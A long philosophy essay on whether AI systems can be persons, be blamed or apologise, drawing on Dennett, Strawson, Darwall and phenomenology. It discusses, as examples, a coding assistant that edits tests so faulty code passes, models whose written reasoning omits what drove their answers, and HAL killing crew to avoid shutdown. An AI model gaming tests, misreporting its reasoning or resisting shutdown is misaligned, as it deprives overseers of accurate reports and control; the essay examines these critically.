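Dennett's argument for self-consciousness starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's claim that we can hold someone responsible for an action only if they were aware of it under the description for which we blame them. For example, an employee who hides a fault by replacing a test she believes is out of date knows that she is editing a test, but not that she is hiding a fault. Dennett explains that awareness matters because it lets a person say what they were doing and why. Only someone who can give and hear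 reasons can be argued out of a course of action, and he thinks we can't hold anyone responsible in a matter where they can't listen to reason.

Harry Frankfurt had argued that persons also care about which of their desires they act on. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt calls a creature that has desires but no wishes about those desires a "wanton". Dennett adds that the smoker has to treat herself as she would another person, asking why she wants the cigarette and then arguing with herself or bribing herself. Taking a pill to remove the craving wouldn't count, because it bypasses her reason. Dennett doesn't believe anyone can persuade themselves without conscious thought, though the bird can deceive the fox without it.

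This is quite close to answerability, and it takes more than a prompt apology.

Dennett won't say that the six conditions together are enough to make something a person. They describe an ideal that nobody fully meets, and any cutoff below it would be arbitrary. He draws the strange conclusion that when someone knowingly and freely does wrong, the evidence of their guilt is also a reason to doubt that they are a person. This makes more sense as a reminder that we measure people against an ideal, because we blame imperfect people all the time, and a literal reading would give the most deliberate criminals the best excuse.

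### Deep Blue and HAL

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020, first published in the 1990s), Dennett asks when a machine could be guilty of a crime. In 1981, a malfunctioning robot arm at a Japanese factory pushed a repairman against a machine that crushed him. This was an industrial accident rather than murder, because murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind. A purpose or a belief can be enough for *mens rea*, even if the killer feels nothing.

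IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had limited purposes and beliefs. When it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, the computer found the winning moves, not its designers. With its own king under fierce attack, it took a stray pawn, which no grandmaster watching would have dared to do. Dennett therefore credits Deep Blue with the win, just as he credits Kasparov, not his teachers, with winning the match.

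But Dennett doesn't think this amounts to moral responsibility. A human grandmaster might lose on purpose to save a life, and we might blame one who refused. Deep Blue can't do that or cheat, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. It also lacks higher-order intentionality, so it can't examine or criticise the way it plays. It avoids searching the same line of play twice, but its designers built that rule in.

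HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills four of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it. Unlike Deep Blue, it comments on its own thoughts, for instance saying that it can't shake off a suspicion about the mission. It also assures Dave, the surviving astronaut, of its enthusiasm for the mission, and viewers can't tell whether it is sincere. For Dennett, that uncertainty counts in HAL's favour, because only something that could mean such a statement could also make it insincerely.

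Dennett then considers how a lawyer might defend HAL. It may have had a breakdown, or its training may have been a kind of brainwashing, in which case we would need to know whether it could still respond to reasons. It may also have acted under duress, if it thought disconnection meant death and didn't understand that Dave could reverse it. Or it may have believed that the mission mattered more than anything else. Dennett doesn't reach a verdict, but these defences make sense only for something that, unlike the robot arm, could have been guilty.

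The example is more convincing because it is fiction. In the novel, Arthur C. Clarke tells readers what HAL is aware of, so they don't have to infer it from what HAL says. A real system might talk about its suspicions only because people talk about theirs in the texts it learned from.

### Counterfeit people

In May 2023, Dennett warned in *The Atlantic* that AI now lets anyone make "counterfeit people" who can pass for real online. He called them the most dangerous artefacts in human history and wanted governments to ban making them or passing them on, as they do with counterfeit money. He also proposed watermarks like those that protect banknotes, and strict liability for the companies responsible. He feared that counterfeit people would destroy the trust society depends on and manipulate citizens into giving up their freedom.

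This sounds odd coming from Dennett. One commenter on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* asked what he could say to someone who finds it *useful* to treat counterfeit people as real. Another complained that he had made usefulness the test for forty years and now owed everyone a way to tell real from counterfeit. Dennett had partly invited the objection. He equates our tendency to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person with adopting the intentional stance, in a passage quoted in Schliesser's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber. In his 1973 terms, that tendency would be the personal stance.

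Separating the two stances removes most of the conflict. Schliesser points out that every person is an intentional system, but it doesn't follow that every intentional system is a person. A chatbot can therefore be a real intentional system but a counterfeit person, because it gets people to take the personal stance toward it without meeting the other conditions of personhood.

Inviting people to take a stance can also be dangerous even when the stance predicts well. Suppose a lonely man exchanges messages every night with a chatbot that poses as a woman who loves him. By taking the intentional stance, he correctly predicts that it will ask about his day, sound hurt if he is late and eventually mention a hospital bill. But he sends money for the bill because he thinks somebody is ill and will be grateful, and he is likely to lose more if the character is more consistent.

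Dennett had described the same kind of trap in *Conditions of Personhood*, where he recalls advice to forgers of antique furniture to drill an obvious hole through a finished table with a modern electric drill. The buyer reasons that nobody would do this without a purpose, so the table must have stood in somebody's home and must be genuine. The trick works only on buyers who look for reasons behind what they see, which is normally a sensible habit.

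Schliesser shares the concern but doubts the comparison with money. He argues that counterfeiting mainly harmed rulers, who needed to control the currency, and that fake coins sometimes helped trade when real ones were scarce. He also worries that fear of deception could lead governments to build a surveillance society. This is a good reason to be careful about Dennett's remedies, but the lonely man would still have wanted to know what he was talking to.

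### Infants, apes and talking computers

The defence of Dennett's warning assumes that his conditions can separate real persons from counterfeits. Wilson argues that they can't, because they are all pragmatic. On Wilson's reading, we should ascribe even self-consciousness to a system if and only if doing so is useful, whether or not anything in the system corresponds to it.

He first objects that this excludes too many people. We don't need to attribute third-order intentions to a newborn or a patient in a coma to predict what they will do, yet we owe both of them a great deal. It also seems to let people exclude anyone they like. If I want your kidneys for my sick father, I can take the physical stance towards you and cut them out without considering your beliefs.

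The kidney example depends on a reading that Dennett can reject. He defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour *can* at least sometimes be explained by beliefs and desires, and you remain such a system whatever I want from you. Wilson considers this reply and thinks it conflicts with other passages, but Dennett later insists that the success of the stance is an objective matter, which supports the reply.

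Infants are a harder case. Dennett accepts that we deny them at least some crucial elements of personhood, which is right if the question is whom we can blame. But his moral persons have rights as well as responsibilities, and a baby has rights long before anyone can hold it responsible. The six conditions therefore explain who can be held responsible much more convincingly than they explain who deserves protection. If a machine fails to meet them, we have a reason not to blame it, but its failure doesn't show that we may treat it however we like.

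Wilson also objects that the conditions admit too many things. Some specialists think that apes and porpoises communicate, and a player may find it useful to suppose that a chess computer intends to mislead him about its strategy. The chess computer is the weaker example, because bluffing doesn't show that a machine can communicate. Communication in Grice's sense succeeds through the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention, whereas a bluff fails once the opponent recognises the intention behind it.

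Wilson thinks Dennett would have to accept a computer that really communicates as a full moral person. Dennett's treatment of HAL suggests that he would, if the computer could also examine its own reasons and change its mind because of them. But the lonely man's chatbot could also say the right things about its reasons, so the man can't determine whether it is a moral person by finding that its messages make sense.

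## Strawson's participant attitude and blaming AI systems

Dennett's six conditions describe what a being must be like before we can blame it. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, started instead with what people feel when others treat them well or badly, and asked what people take for granted when they have those feelings.

Strawson was writing about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events fix everything people do, though he said he did not know exactly what the thesis was. Those he called pessimists thought that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame. Optimists replied that blame and punishment would still be justified because they are useful for regulating behaviour. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that usefulness is the wrong basis for blame as we ordinarily understand it. But he thought we could find what the optimists had left out by looking at human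 relationships, without denying determinism. A similar dispute has arisen over AI, as some philosophers now argue that blaming machines is justified because it is useful.

### Resentment and the demand for goodwill

Strawson used two examples to show how much we care about other people's attitudes towards us, over and above what they do to us. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt just as much as if they do it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way that you won't resent the accident. You also feel grateful to someone who meant to do you a favour, but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit you.

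Strawson called resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings and the like reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that others show. They rest on a demand that others show us some degree of goodwill, and we demand more of it from friends than from strangers on a train. Forgiveness makes sense only given this demand. When I ask you to forgive me, I admit that others could properly resent the attitude I showed, and I give that attitude up. If you forgive me, you accept this and let go of your resentment.

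Someone who is open to feelings such as resentment towards another person takes the participant attitude towards them. The alternative is the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". We may still fear or pity them, but we don't resent them. Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, recalls Strawson's remark that if our attitude towards someone is wholly objective, we can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with them.

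A clever manipulator who reads people accurately but never reasons with them combines the objective attitude with Dennett's intentional stance. The participant attitude is closer to Dennett's personal stance, but Dennett described moral commitment as a choice, whereas Strawson thought we take the participant attitude naturally and couldn't give it up altogether. He thought we can set it aside for a while, such as when a relationship becomes too much of a strain.

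### Excusing an act and exempting an agent

Strawson describes two ways to prevent resentment. One is to offer an excuse, such as "He didn't mean to", "He didn't know" or "He was pushed". An excuse concerns one act. It suggests that the injury wasn't a sign of ill will, and leaves the agent as responsible as anyone else for whatever he does next. The other is to ask for an exemption, by saying "He's only a child" or "He's a hopeless schizophrenic". An exemption concerns the agent, and suggests that we should stop demanding the usual goodwill from him at all. Strawson also mentions temporary exemptions, as when someone is acting under hypnosis or "wasn't himself".

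Suppose the developer whose customers got the wrong refunds complains to the company that sells the coding assistant. If the company replies that the assistant had no way of knowing the tests were right, it is offering an excuse, and the developer can expect the assistant to do better once it knows. If the company replies that the assistant is only software, it is claiming an exemption. Giving both replies is awkward, because something that can't be held responsible doesn't need an excuse. If the developer accepts the exemption, the obvious next question is what the company itself did wrong.

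### What the participant attitude involves

Strawson described the participant attitude as one of involvement in a human relationship. Critics have long complained that this is too vague, and Beglin gives the example of a baby's parents. The parents are deeply involved in a human relationship with the baby, but they mostly see the baby as someone to look after and bring up, which is closer to the objective attitude. Something more specific than involvement must explain why we resent adults and not babies.

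One possibility, which Beglin develops from work by Pamela Hieronymi, is that we care about other people's conduct because it affects which values actually count in our community. If enough people treat me as an inferior, then in practice I become one. But a disease could do this too by killing everyone who treats me as an equal, and I couldn't sensibly resent the disease. And if a politician's racist speech backfires and increases support for immigrants, people can still resent the speech. Lawrence Stern suggested instead that participants are open to having their minds changed by each other. This doesn't work either, because people who resent someone's conduct are often quite certain that the other person was wrong.

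On Beglin's own account, we treat others as participants when we see them as partners in working out what should matter between us. He imagines an engaged couple, Fabiana and Matt. Matt wants Fabiana to take his surname, but she wants to keep hers because it stands for her independence. If he gives in only because he has a headache and is tired of the subject, she keeps her name, but she wanted him to see why it matters. She also wouldn't be satisfied with a button that changed his mind for him.

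AI developers have something like that button. They can retrain a model until it stops editing tests, and most of their customers would be happy with the result. On Beglin's account, a customer who would be just as content with retraining as with persuasion doesn't have the participant attitude towards the assistant, even if they swear at it, because they only want it to work.

### Blame as a demand addressed to someone

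The philosopher Gary Watson explained exemptions in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987) by arguing that reactive attitudes are a form of communication. When we resent someone, we at least implicitly address a demand to them, and this makes sense only if they can understand it. A small child is exempt because the child can't yet fully understand the demand.

Watson illustrated a problem with this theory through the case of Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and then ate what was left of their lunch. Harris seemed entirely deaf to moral demands, so the theory might exempt him from responsibility. Robert H. Wallace calls it a disturbing consequence that extreme evil would free someone from responsibility. The natural reply is that Harris understood what other people expected of him, even if he didn't accept it. But he had suffered terrible abuse as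 a child, and it isn't clear that someone whom nobody treated decently can fully understand why decency matters.

Stephen Darwall developed the idea of address further in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If a man is standing on your foot, you have the authority to demand that he move, without having to argue that the world would be better with less pain in it or appeal to his affection for you. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen explain in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) that such a demand also assumes that he can recognise your authority and move his foot for that reason. In Darwall's terms, you both need the competence to understand such demands and the authority to make them, so he could demand the same of you. If he disagrees with a demand, he can respect you by giving his reasons instead of complying. If a robot vacuum cleaner were on your foot, you would just lift it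 off rather than demand that it move.

### The argument against blaming AI

These ideas provide an argument against blaming AI systems:

1. To blame something is to address a moral demand to it.
2. It makes sense to address a moral demand only to something that can grasp the demand and respond to it as a demand.
3. Present AI systems can't do this.
4. So it makes no sense to blame present AI systems.

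The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, make points that can be used against all three premises, though they conclude only that we have a "pro tanto" reason to blame AI systems, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. They assume that many AI systems have something like beliefs and goals and act on them, but they don't think this makes a system blameworthy, since the same is true of toddlers and many animals.

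Altehenger and Menges argue that blame isn't always a demand. We often blame people silently or behind their backs, and calmly unfriending someone online can be a way of blaming them. Americans still condemn the slaveholders, who are dead and can't hear them. On this view, blame can be a protest made largely for the benefit of the people protesting and anyone listening. Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. Pedestrians can stand up for their own safety by protesting against these priorities, whether or not the car understands them.

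These examples show that blame needn't reach the person blamed, but it is less clear that they show blame doesn't need a suitable target. An angry letter left in a drawer is still addressed to someone, and the slaveholders could have understood the demand when they were alive, whereas the car could never have understood it. Altehenger and Menges might say that the car's priorities are enough to make it a target. But a wolf also has priorities, and a farmer who has lost lambs to it doesn't protest against them. He may well protest against the officials who reintroduced wolves to the area, just as the pedestrians would probably protest to the car's manufacturer.

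**Must the target be able to grasp the demand?** Parents blame children who only half understand what they did wrong, and this is partly how children come to understand. So perhaps blaming an AI system would also make sense if the system could learn from it. Altehenger and Menges describe two ways it could learn. A human supervisor could review people's complaints and reprogram the system, or the system could train itself on a large collection of examples of blame. They think machines might respond to blame better than people do, because a machine wouldn't suffer from weakness of will, and a well-programmed one wouldn't blame somebody else.

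But a system can learn from complaints without understanding what they are about. A coding assistant trained on complaints about weakened tests might just learn to weaken tests in ways that developers don't notice. A child can learn the wrong lesson too, but parents can explain why cheating is wrong and hope that the child will understand. If all that matters is that behaviour changes, blame is just another training signal, and we have returned to the optimists' view, which Strawson thought left something out.

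The premise about whether present AI systems can respond to moral demands is the most likely to go out of date. In a paper accepted in April 2023, Altehenger and Menges thought moral conversation with AI systems wasn't possible yet, because even ChatGPT couldn't explain or justify its decisions. Assistants now justify themselves at length when asked, but the justification may not describe what actually produced the behaviour. For example, some models left a hint that decided their answer out of their written reasoning.

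A more basic objection is that these systems have no beliefs, emotions or consciousness, which van der Rijt and colleagues call by far the dominant view. The evidence Goldstein and Levinstein collected makes the claim about beliefs less certain than its dominance suggests. Some also dispute whether consciousness matters here. Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes, such as love, without being conscious. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects the common argument that machines can't have emotions because they can't have feelings, but does not claim to have proved that machines can have emotions.

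Neither position shows that any existing system grasps moral demands. An assistant would give good evidence of this grasp if it accepted fair criticism, argued against unfair criticism, and applied what it had accepted to new cases where nobody was checking. It might do all of this on some tasks and fail on others, so the premise might have to be judged separately for each system and each kind of demand. The philosopher Christian List, whom Altehenger and Menges cite, sees no reason in principle why an AI couldn't meet the conditions for moral responsibility. The argument above is compatible with his view because it concerns only present systems.

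### Feeling resentment and having reasons to show it

People feel something like resentment towards machines. *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes the writer's irritation with LinkedIn, which kept sending notifications and made them very tedious to turn off. The writer felt manipulated and used, and distinguishes this from anger at a machine that simply doesn't work, because the feeling was a reaction to the values the app seemed to express.

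People can feel resentment that isn't fitting. An emotion is fitting if its object really is the way the emotion presents it. Fear fits dangerous things, so a person's terror of a harmless spider is real but unfitting. Resentment presents someone as having shown us ill will or too little regard. *Once More to the Limits of Evil* describes how many philosophers, following Strawson, try to discover the conditions of moral responsibility by examining when emotions such as resentment are fitting. In the case of LinkedIn, resentment fits fairly easily if its object is the people who decided how hard it should be to turn the notifications off.

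Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, suggests that frustration with AI systems that disappoint us is normally fine but may become a problem as the systems grow more sophisticated. One reason for concern is that the better a system imitates someone with attitudes towards us, the harder it is to tell from our feelings whether we have been wronged.

People can also have practical reasons to act as if resentment were fitting. If someone offers you a thousand pounds to resent your kettle, you have a good reason to try, or at least to pretend. But the money doesn't make it true that the kettle has wronged you. Darwall uses the name "Strawson's Point" for the thesis that the good effects of blame are the wrong kind of reason to warrant it in its own terms.

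Altehenger and Menges make a practical case by listing what blame does for us and asking how much of it would still work with an AI system as the target. They exclude retribution, because they see nothing good in making the guilty suffer and doubt that blame could hurt an AI system anyway. But they think blame could still do several other things. For example, if a robot waiter serves white customers before everyone else, a guest who angrily objects can show the other customers that she rejects racism and is on their side. In another example, a household has trained an AI system to put drawing up a good staff rota first, but it starts hunting for bargains online instead, which leads to quarrels and unfair dismissals. The users may stop relying on it and order another. This would count as blame on T. M. Scanlon's theory, which holds that to blame someone is roughly to recognise that they have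 damaged a relationship and to change one's attitude to them accordingly.

They then use the fact that blame doesn't hurt machines to support their conclusion. We normally avoid blaming people who aren't blameworthy because it would be unfair to hurt them. If an AI system can't be hurt, that objection doesn't apply, and we might be justified in blaming it even if it isn't blameworthy.

This removes a moral objection to blaming machines, but it doesn't make blame fitting. Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is fully appropriate only when its target is blameworthy, so they disagree with the argument against blaming AI less than they first appear to. Someone could hold that resenting the robot waiter is unfitting but that the guest has a good reason to object to it out loud.

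The practical case has a difficulty too. Altehenger and Menges adopt David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas's suggestion that blame reliably signals someone's values because it is almost automatic and therefore hard to fake. If people start blaming machines on purpose to send the signal, their blame will no longer be automatic, and others will have less reason to trust it. The household's decision to replace the rota system doesn't have this problem, but it is hard to see why we should call it blame. People also stop relying on a weather forecast that keeps being wrong, and they needn't think it has let them down morally.

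Blaming the machine could also let its makers escape blame. Altehenger and Menges give three answers to this worry. First, they accept that such worries can outweigh their reason for blaming AI systems. Second, sometimes no human is to blame, so nobody escapes blame. Third, the person responsible is sometimes absent when the victim needs immediate support. The third answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but the guest in the restaurant could support the other customers just as well by speaking to them or sending for the manager.

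Not everyone agrees that Strawson would have opposed practical grounds. McGeer (2014) reads his defence of responsibility as partly consequentialist, appealing to the good effects of our practices. This is compatible with Strawson's Point if those effects justify having a practice of blame, while its rules permit blame only for ill will or lack of regard. A society might then extend the practice to machines because of the benefits, much as it allows companies to own property, but it would still have to decide what counts as ill will in a machine.

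### An apology from a chatbot

In October 2024, a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that one of its answers a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this must be, and that the user's trust was important to it. It then asked what the topic had been. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) use this and similar exchanges in *Chatbot apologies* to argue that chatbots can't really apologise.

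They contrast two extremes of apology. One is the rote apology, such as a recorded message that apologises for keeping callers on hold, where music would do just as well. The other is what Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, which has twelve features. Among them, the person apologising gets the facts right, accepts responsibility for a wrong that really was theirs, names the moral principle they broke, which they share with the victim, feels sorrow or guilt, and commits to not doing it again. Few human apologies have all twelve features, so the fact that a chatbot's apology lacks most of them shows only that it isn't one of the weightiest kind.

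Magnus and colleagues therefore add two arguments. The linguistic argument is that an apology, like a judge's verdict, is an act that requires the right standing. It also requires attitudes about oneself. A chatbot may say "I" only because people do so in its training data, and repeating someone else's "I am angry" doesn't make you believe that you are angry. The moral argument is that an apology repairs a relationship between two people who can each recognise the other as responsible. The person apologising must be able to make and keep a commitment, but many chatbots forget everything when the conversation ends.

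Mallory thinks users only pretend that a chatbot makes statements, and one could reply that they only pretend that it apologises too. Magnus and colleagues answer that these are different kinds of pretence. When a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, you go along with the fiction of a hunter in the sky because it helps you find a star. A child who uses the sofa as a fire engine cares about the imaginary fire engine, not the sofa. Similarly, they argue, you can learn something about the world by treating a chatbot's statements as if someone were making them, but if you treat its apology as sincere, you learn only about an imaginary chatbot.

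This is too strong, because an apology can contain useful information. If the coding assistant writes, "I'm sorry, I changed three tests so that they would accept any refund amount," the developer learns what to repair. Magnus and colleagues themselves allow that apologies from better chatbots could be informative if the chatbots apologised more for serious mistakes than for small ones and refused to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The developer can check whether the assistant would refuse by accusing it of deleting a customer database that is still there. If it apologises just as readily for that, its apology for the tests was no evidence that it had recognised a mistake.

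The argument from memory also depends on the product. A coding assistant could write "never change a test without asking" in a file it reads at the start of every job, and would then probably follow that rule long after the conversation ended. As Magnus and colleagues would say, better behaviour afterwards doesn't prove a change of heart. But reform is a large part of what people want from an apology, and the developer could get that even if the assistant felt no remorse.

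The assistant can't give the developer a reason to forgive it in Strawson's sense unless it had an attitude that others could properly resent and has now given that attitude up. The firm, however, owes its customers an apology, because it took their money and installed the new version without reading the changes. It can't have the assistant apologize on its behalf.

### Caligula's horse

According to legend, the Roman emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse Incitatus a consul. Van der Rijt and colleagues imagine the senators having to listen respectfully to the horse's opinions, which would be humiliating. They think people who treat chatbots as moral partners humiliate themselves in a similar way.

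The argument relies on Darwall's view that a person's dignity consists in their standing as an equal, with the authority to make demands on others. Self-respect requires us not to act as if we had a lower standing than we do. People who recognise each other's authority remain equals, but if I recognise the authority of something that can't recognise mine, I submit to it. Since chatbots can't recognise anyone's authority, someone who treats a chatbot as a fellow member of the moral community offends against their own dignity, even if nobody else is involved.

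The offence depends on how people use the chatbot. Van der Rijt and colleagues see nothing wrong with asking for the weather in Oslo. They worry more about a user who asks a chatbot to make their week more productive without neglecting family and friends, because somebody has to judge what counts as neglect. They also object to asking a chatbot for personal advice. Companion chatbots are the worst case, because they are meant to be treated as friends or lovers.

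The objection to the weekly timetable is hard to accept. A reader who follows a book's advice about family life doesn't submit to the book. The user may be unwise to rely on a chatbot's idea of neglect, but asking for its judgement doesn't mean giving up their own, because they can look at the timetable and reject it.

Politeness doesn't seem to be submission, either. Van der Rijt and colleagues agree that thanking a toaster is harmless when it is obviously a joke, and think the trouble starts when someone insists that you mean it. But a person can also thank a chatbot out of habit, or to avoid getting used to being rude, without accepting that it has any authority over them.

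Users of companion chatbots might say that they know they are only pretending, like an actor who kneels to a stage king without becoming his subject. Van der Rijt and colleagues reply that companies often present companions as offering real friendship, and that even sceptical users may slip into believing it. They cite Skjuve and colleagues (2021), who found that users typically started out sceptical and became deeply attached. They accept that companions may relieve loneliness, but hold that putting one's interests above one's dignity is a failure of self-respect. This last reply works only if talking to a companion is undignified. They compare such users to someone who gives up saving for retirement to buy luxury food and toys for their pets. The comparison may fit a person who gives up their friends for a chatbot, but not someone who chats with one on the bus.

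The argument also applies to blame, because on Darwall's view a demand treats the other party as an equal who can understand it. A customer who angrily orders a chatbot to justify itself would therefore violate her own dignity at least as much as one who thanks it. She might look foolish, but it is strange to say that she has humbled herself before the machine.

Caligula, not the horse, insulted the senators by making them behave that way, and this suggests a better explanation of what can go wrong. Van der Rijt and colleagues are most convincing about customer service, where the user often has little choice. Suppose a woman misses a funeral because her train was cancelled, and she writes to the railway company. She wants a refund and also wants someone to acknowledge that the company let her down. A chatbot gives her the full refund and tells her how sorry it is. She has reason to resent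 this, and the company is the right target of her resentment, because it could have had a person read her letter and decided not to.

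## Phenomenology and understanding others through interaction

The woman who missed the funeral got her refund and an apology, but nobody at the railway company had taken in what happened to her. Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that tries to describe such differences as people experience them. Several phenomenologists have argued that interacting with someone feels very different from studying them, and that we understand other people mainly by interacting with them.

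Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology around 1900. As Yun, Taranova and colleagues explain in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), he was responding to materialists such as Jacob Moleschott, who had written that there would be no thoughts without phosphorus. Husserl set aside the question of what produces thought and all assumptions about what things really are, and described how things appear to us. For example, someone looking at a house sees only the front, but sees it as the front of something that has a back. This description of the experience remains true even if the house turns out to be a film set. Drummond (2008) distinguishes this broad sense of phenomenology from a narrower one that he draws from Thomas Nagel, which concerns what it is like to have an experience.

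### Studying people and living with them

In *Ideas II*, published after his death, Husserl distinguished two attitudes towards people. In the naturalistic attitude, we see a person as a body with a mind that depends on it, both part of nature and subject to cause and effect. In the personalistic attitude, we see someone who lives in the same world as we do, where things matter to them and give them reasons to act. We take this attitude whenever we talk, shake hands or quarrel. Suppose a colleague opens a window during a meeting. A physiologist could explain the movement by the heat's effect on her nerves and muscles, but the others in the room understand that she opened the window because she found the room stuffy.

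Dennett's observer could also say that she thought the room was stuffy and wanted fresh air, so the personalistic attitude has a lot in common with the intentional stance. But one of Nozick's Martians could take the intentional stance from orbit, whereas the personalistic attitude belongs to people who share a world with her and may want fresh air too. Husserl also thought that the naturalistic attitude depends on the personalistic one, because scientists are persons who work together and arrive at a purely natural world only by leaving themselves out of it. Dennett comes close to this when he concludes that anyone who theorizes must take the intentional stance towards at least themselves.

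Alfred Schutz applied Husserl's ideas to everyday life in *The Phenomenology of the Social World* (1932). He contrasted observing someone with being in what he called a We-relation with them. A passer-by who watches a man chopping wood can't tell from the movements whether he is doing it for wages, for exercise or for his own stove. The passer-by can guess by remembering why he once chopped wood himself, drawing on what he knows about the man, or working backwards from the result. If the two start talking, he can ask, and the man can correct him if he gets it wrong.

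In a We-relation, two people are in the same place at the same time and each knows that the other is attending to them, whether or not they like each other. Schutz's example is two people watching a bird in flight. Neither knows exactly what the other is experiencing, but each can see the other following the bird, and as he put it, they grow older together while it flies. He contrasted this with how we deal with people we never meet. Someone who posts a letter relies on postal workers to deliver it, but knows them only as people who do that kind of job.

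### Following what someone is doing

Most psychologists and philosophers of mind in the late twentieth century assumed that other people's minds are hidden. Some thought we work out what people are thinking by applying an informal theory of how minds work, and others thought we do it by imagining ourselves in their position. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher argues that we usually don't need to do either. In *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, Miyahara and Shimizu illustrate this view with a woman with her arms full of boxes who pushes down a door handle with her elbow. Anyone can see at once that she is trying to open the door. We can misread people, for instance when a friend smiles politely at someone she despises, but phenomenologists regard such cases as exceptions.

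In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) think that theories like Gallagher's don't go far enough, because they still start from one person looking at another. They cite two experiments with babies. In one, a mother who had been playing with her baby suddenly kept her face still and blank, and the baby became distressed, possibly because it no longer saw any expression. In the other, mother and baby played over a live television link until the researchers replaced the picture of the mother with a recording from earlier in the session. Her face was as lively as before but no longer responded to the baby, who became upset. Later attempts to repeat the second experiment had mixed results, so it is only suggestive.

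Interaction can also take a course that nobody intended. For example, two people meet in a narrow corridor, and both step to the same side, then both to the other. Each wants to get past, but their attempts keep them face to face until one stops and waves the other through. De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that we can't fully explain an encounter by listing what each person intended.

What people mean can change in the same way. De Jaegher and Di Paolo quote a conversation between two people over a video link with a slight delay. One says that a presentation was pretty good. When no answer comes, she adds "if you like that kind of work", and the other replies that he supposes someone has to do it. He may have been about to agree with her, but because of the delay they ended up with a cooler opinion than either might have had at the start. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this participatory sense-making.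 Each person's way of making sense of things affects the other's, and they can arrive at meanings that neither would have reached alone. *Enactive Intersubjectivity* similarly locates social understanding in the moment-to-moment interaction between two people, rather than in "snapshot" acts of theorising by one of them.

### The challenge to Dennett

These ideas suggest an argument against treating the intentional stance as an account of how people understand each other:

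1. Ordinary understanding of other people is not prediction.
2. It depends on people adjusting to each other as they go along.
3. The intentional stance is a way for one party to predict another.
4. So the intentional stance misdescribes ordinary understanding.

The first premise is too strong. A cyclist at a junction wants to know whether a driver will pull out, and parents try to guess when their teenagers will come home. De Jaegher and Di Paolo make the more modest claim that prediction may not be central to everyday social life. That is plausible, since someone who comforts a crying friend may understand her very well without any idea of what she will do next.

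Dennett could reply that interaction is just a good way to detect the pattern that the intentional stance describes. On this view, Schutz's passer-by understands the woodcutter better once they are talking because he can get more evidence by asking questions. He needn't make his predictions consciously either, since Dennett thinks a creature can follow a rule without stating it to itself.

This reply works well for the babies. During the recording, the mother's smiles were the same as before, but they no longer depended on anything the baby did. That dependence is a pattern in Dennett's sense, and a baby can detect it only by doing something and seeing what happens.

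The reply works less well for the conversation about the presentation. If the second speaker had no settled opinion before the pause, there was no pattern for the first speaker to detect, and the exchange produced the opinion he then expressed. Pollsters have the same problem when they ask about something people have never thought about. Dennett can accept that people sometimes have no definite belief, but he then has to accept that interaction also helps create the beliefs it is supposed to detect. He could still insist that the speakers were unconsciously predicting each other throughout, but if every adjustment counts as a prediction, no evidence could show that someone was doing anything else.

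Someone listening in on the call could still explain it very well from the intentional stance, by saying that the first speaker thought the silence meant disagreement and wanted to avoid arguing, and that the second didn't want to seem too enthusiastic. So the argument succeeds against anyone who thinks understanding people consists in predicting them, but it leaves Dennett's theory of what beliefs are mostly intact.

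This matters in practice for the developer with the broken refunds. If she asks the assistant, "Did you change the tests because you thought they were out of date?", it may well agree, and its explanation may reflect her question more than what happened during the repair. She would do better to ask an open question and compare the answer with the record of what the assistant read and changed.

### The phenomenal stance

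In 2006, Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack added the phenomenal stance to Dennett's stances. Taking this stance towards something means regarding it as a subject of experience that can feel pain, joy or boredom. Theriault and Young (2014), in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology*, argue that the intentional stance fails to capture our moral concern for others, and that adding the phenomenal stance accounts for that concern more completely.

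A person can take the intentional stance without the phenomenal stance, and vice versa. A chess player who says that the computer wants to keep its rook doesn't feel sorry for the computer when it loses the rook. The parents of a baby with colic can't predict much from its beliefs, but they have no doubt that it is in pain. The phenomenal stance also explains why we owe babies protection better than Dennett's six conditions of personhood do, because a baby can suffer whether or not it can answer for its actions.

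But someone can ascribe experience to another person without caring about them, since a torturer relies on the victim's ability to feel pain. *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance* (Wyrwa, 2025) raises further problems. Research suggests that ordinary people have no general concept of conscious experience. Supporters of the phenomenal stance also tend to equate conscious states with emotional ones, although seeing a patch of blue is a conscious state that need not involve emotion. Wyrwa proposes that our sense of who can be wronged follows our ascriptions of emotions and moods, and he calls ascribing these states the affective stance. This seems right for chatbots at least. Few people would worry about a chatbot that said it could see the blue in their photograph, but many might if it said it was lonely.

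### What a chatbot brings to a conversation

A conversation with a chatbot has several of the features that phenomenologists emphasise. The chatbot takes turns and responds to what the user writes, which the recording of the mother couldn't do. It can also repair misunderstandings. If a user asks about a bank and then explains that they meant a river bank, the chatbot will stop discussing mortgages.

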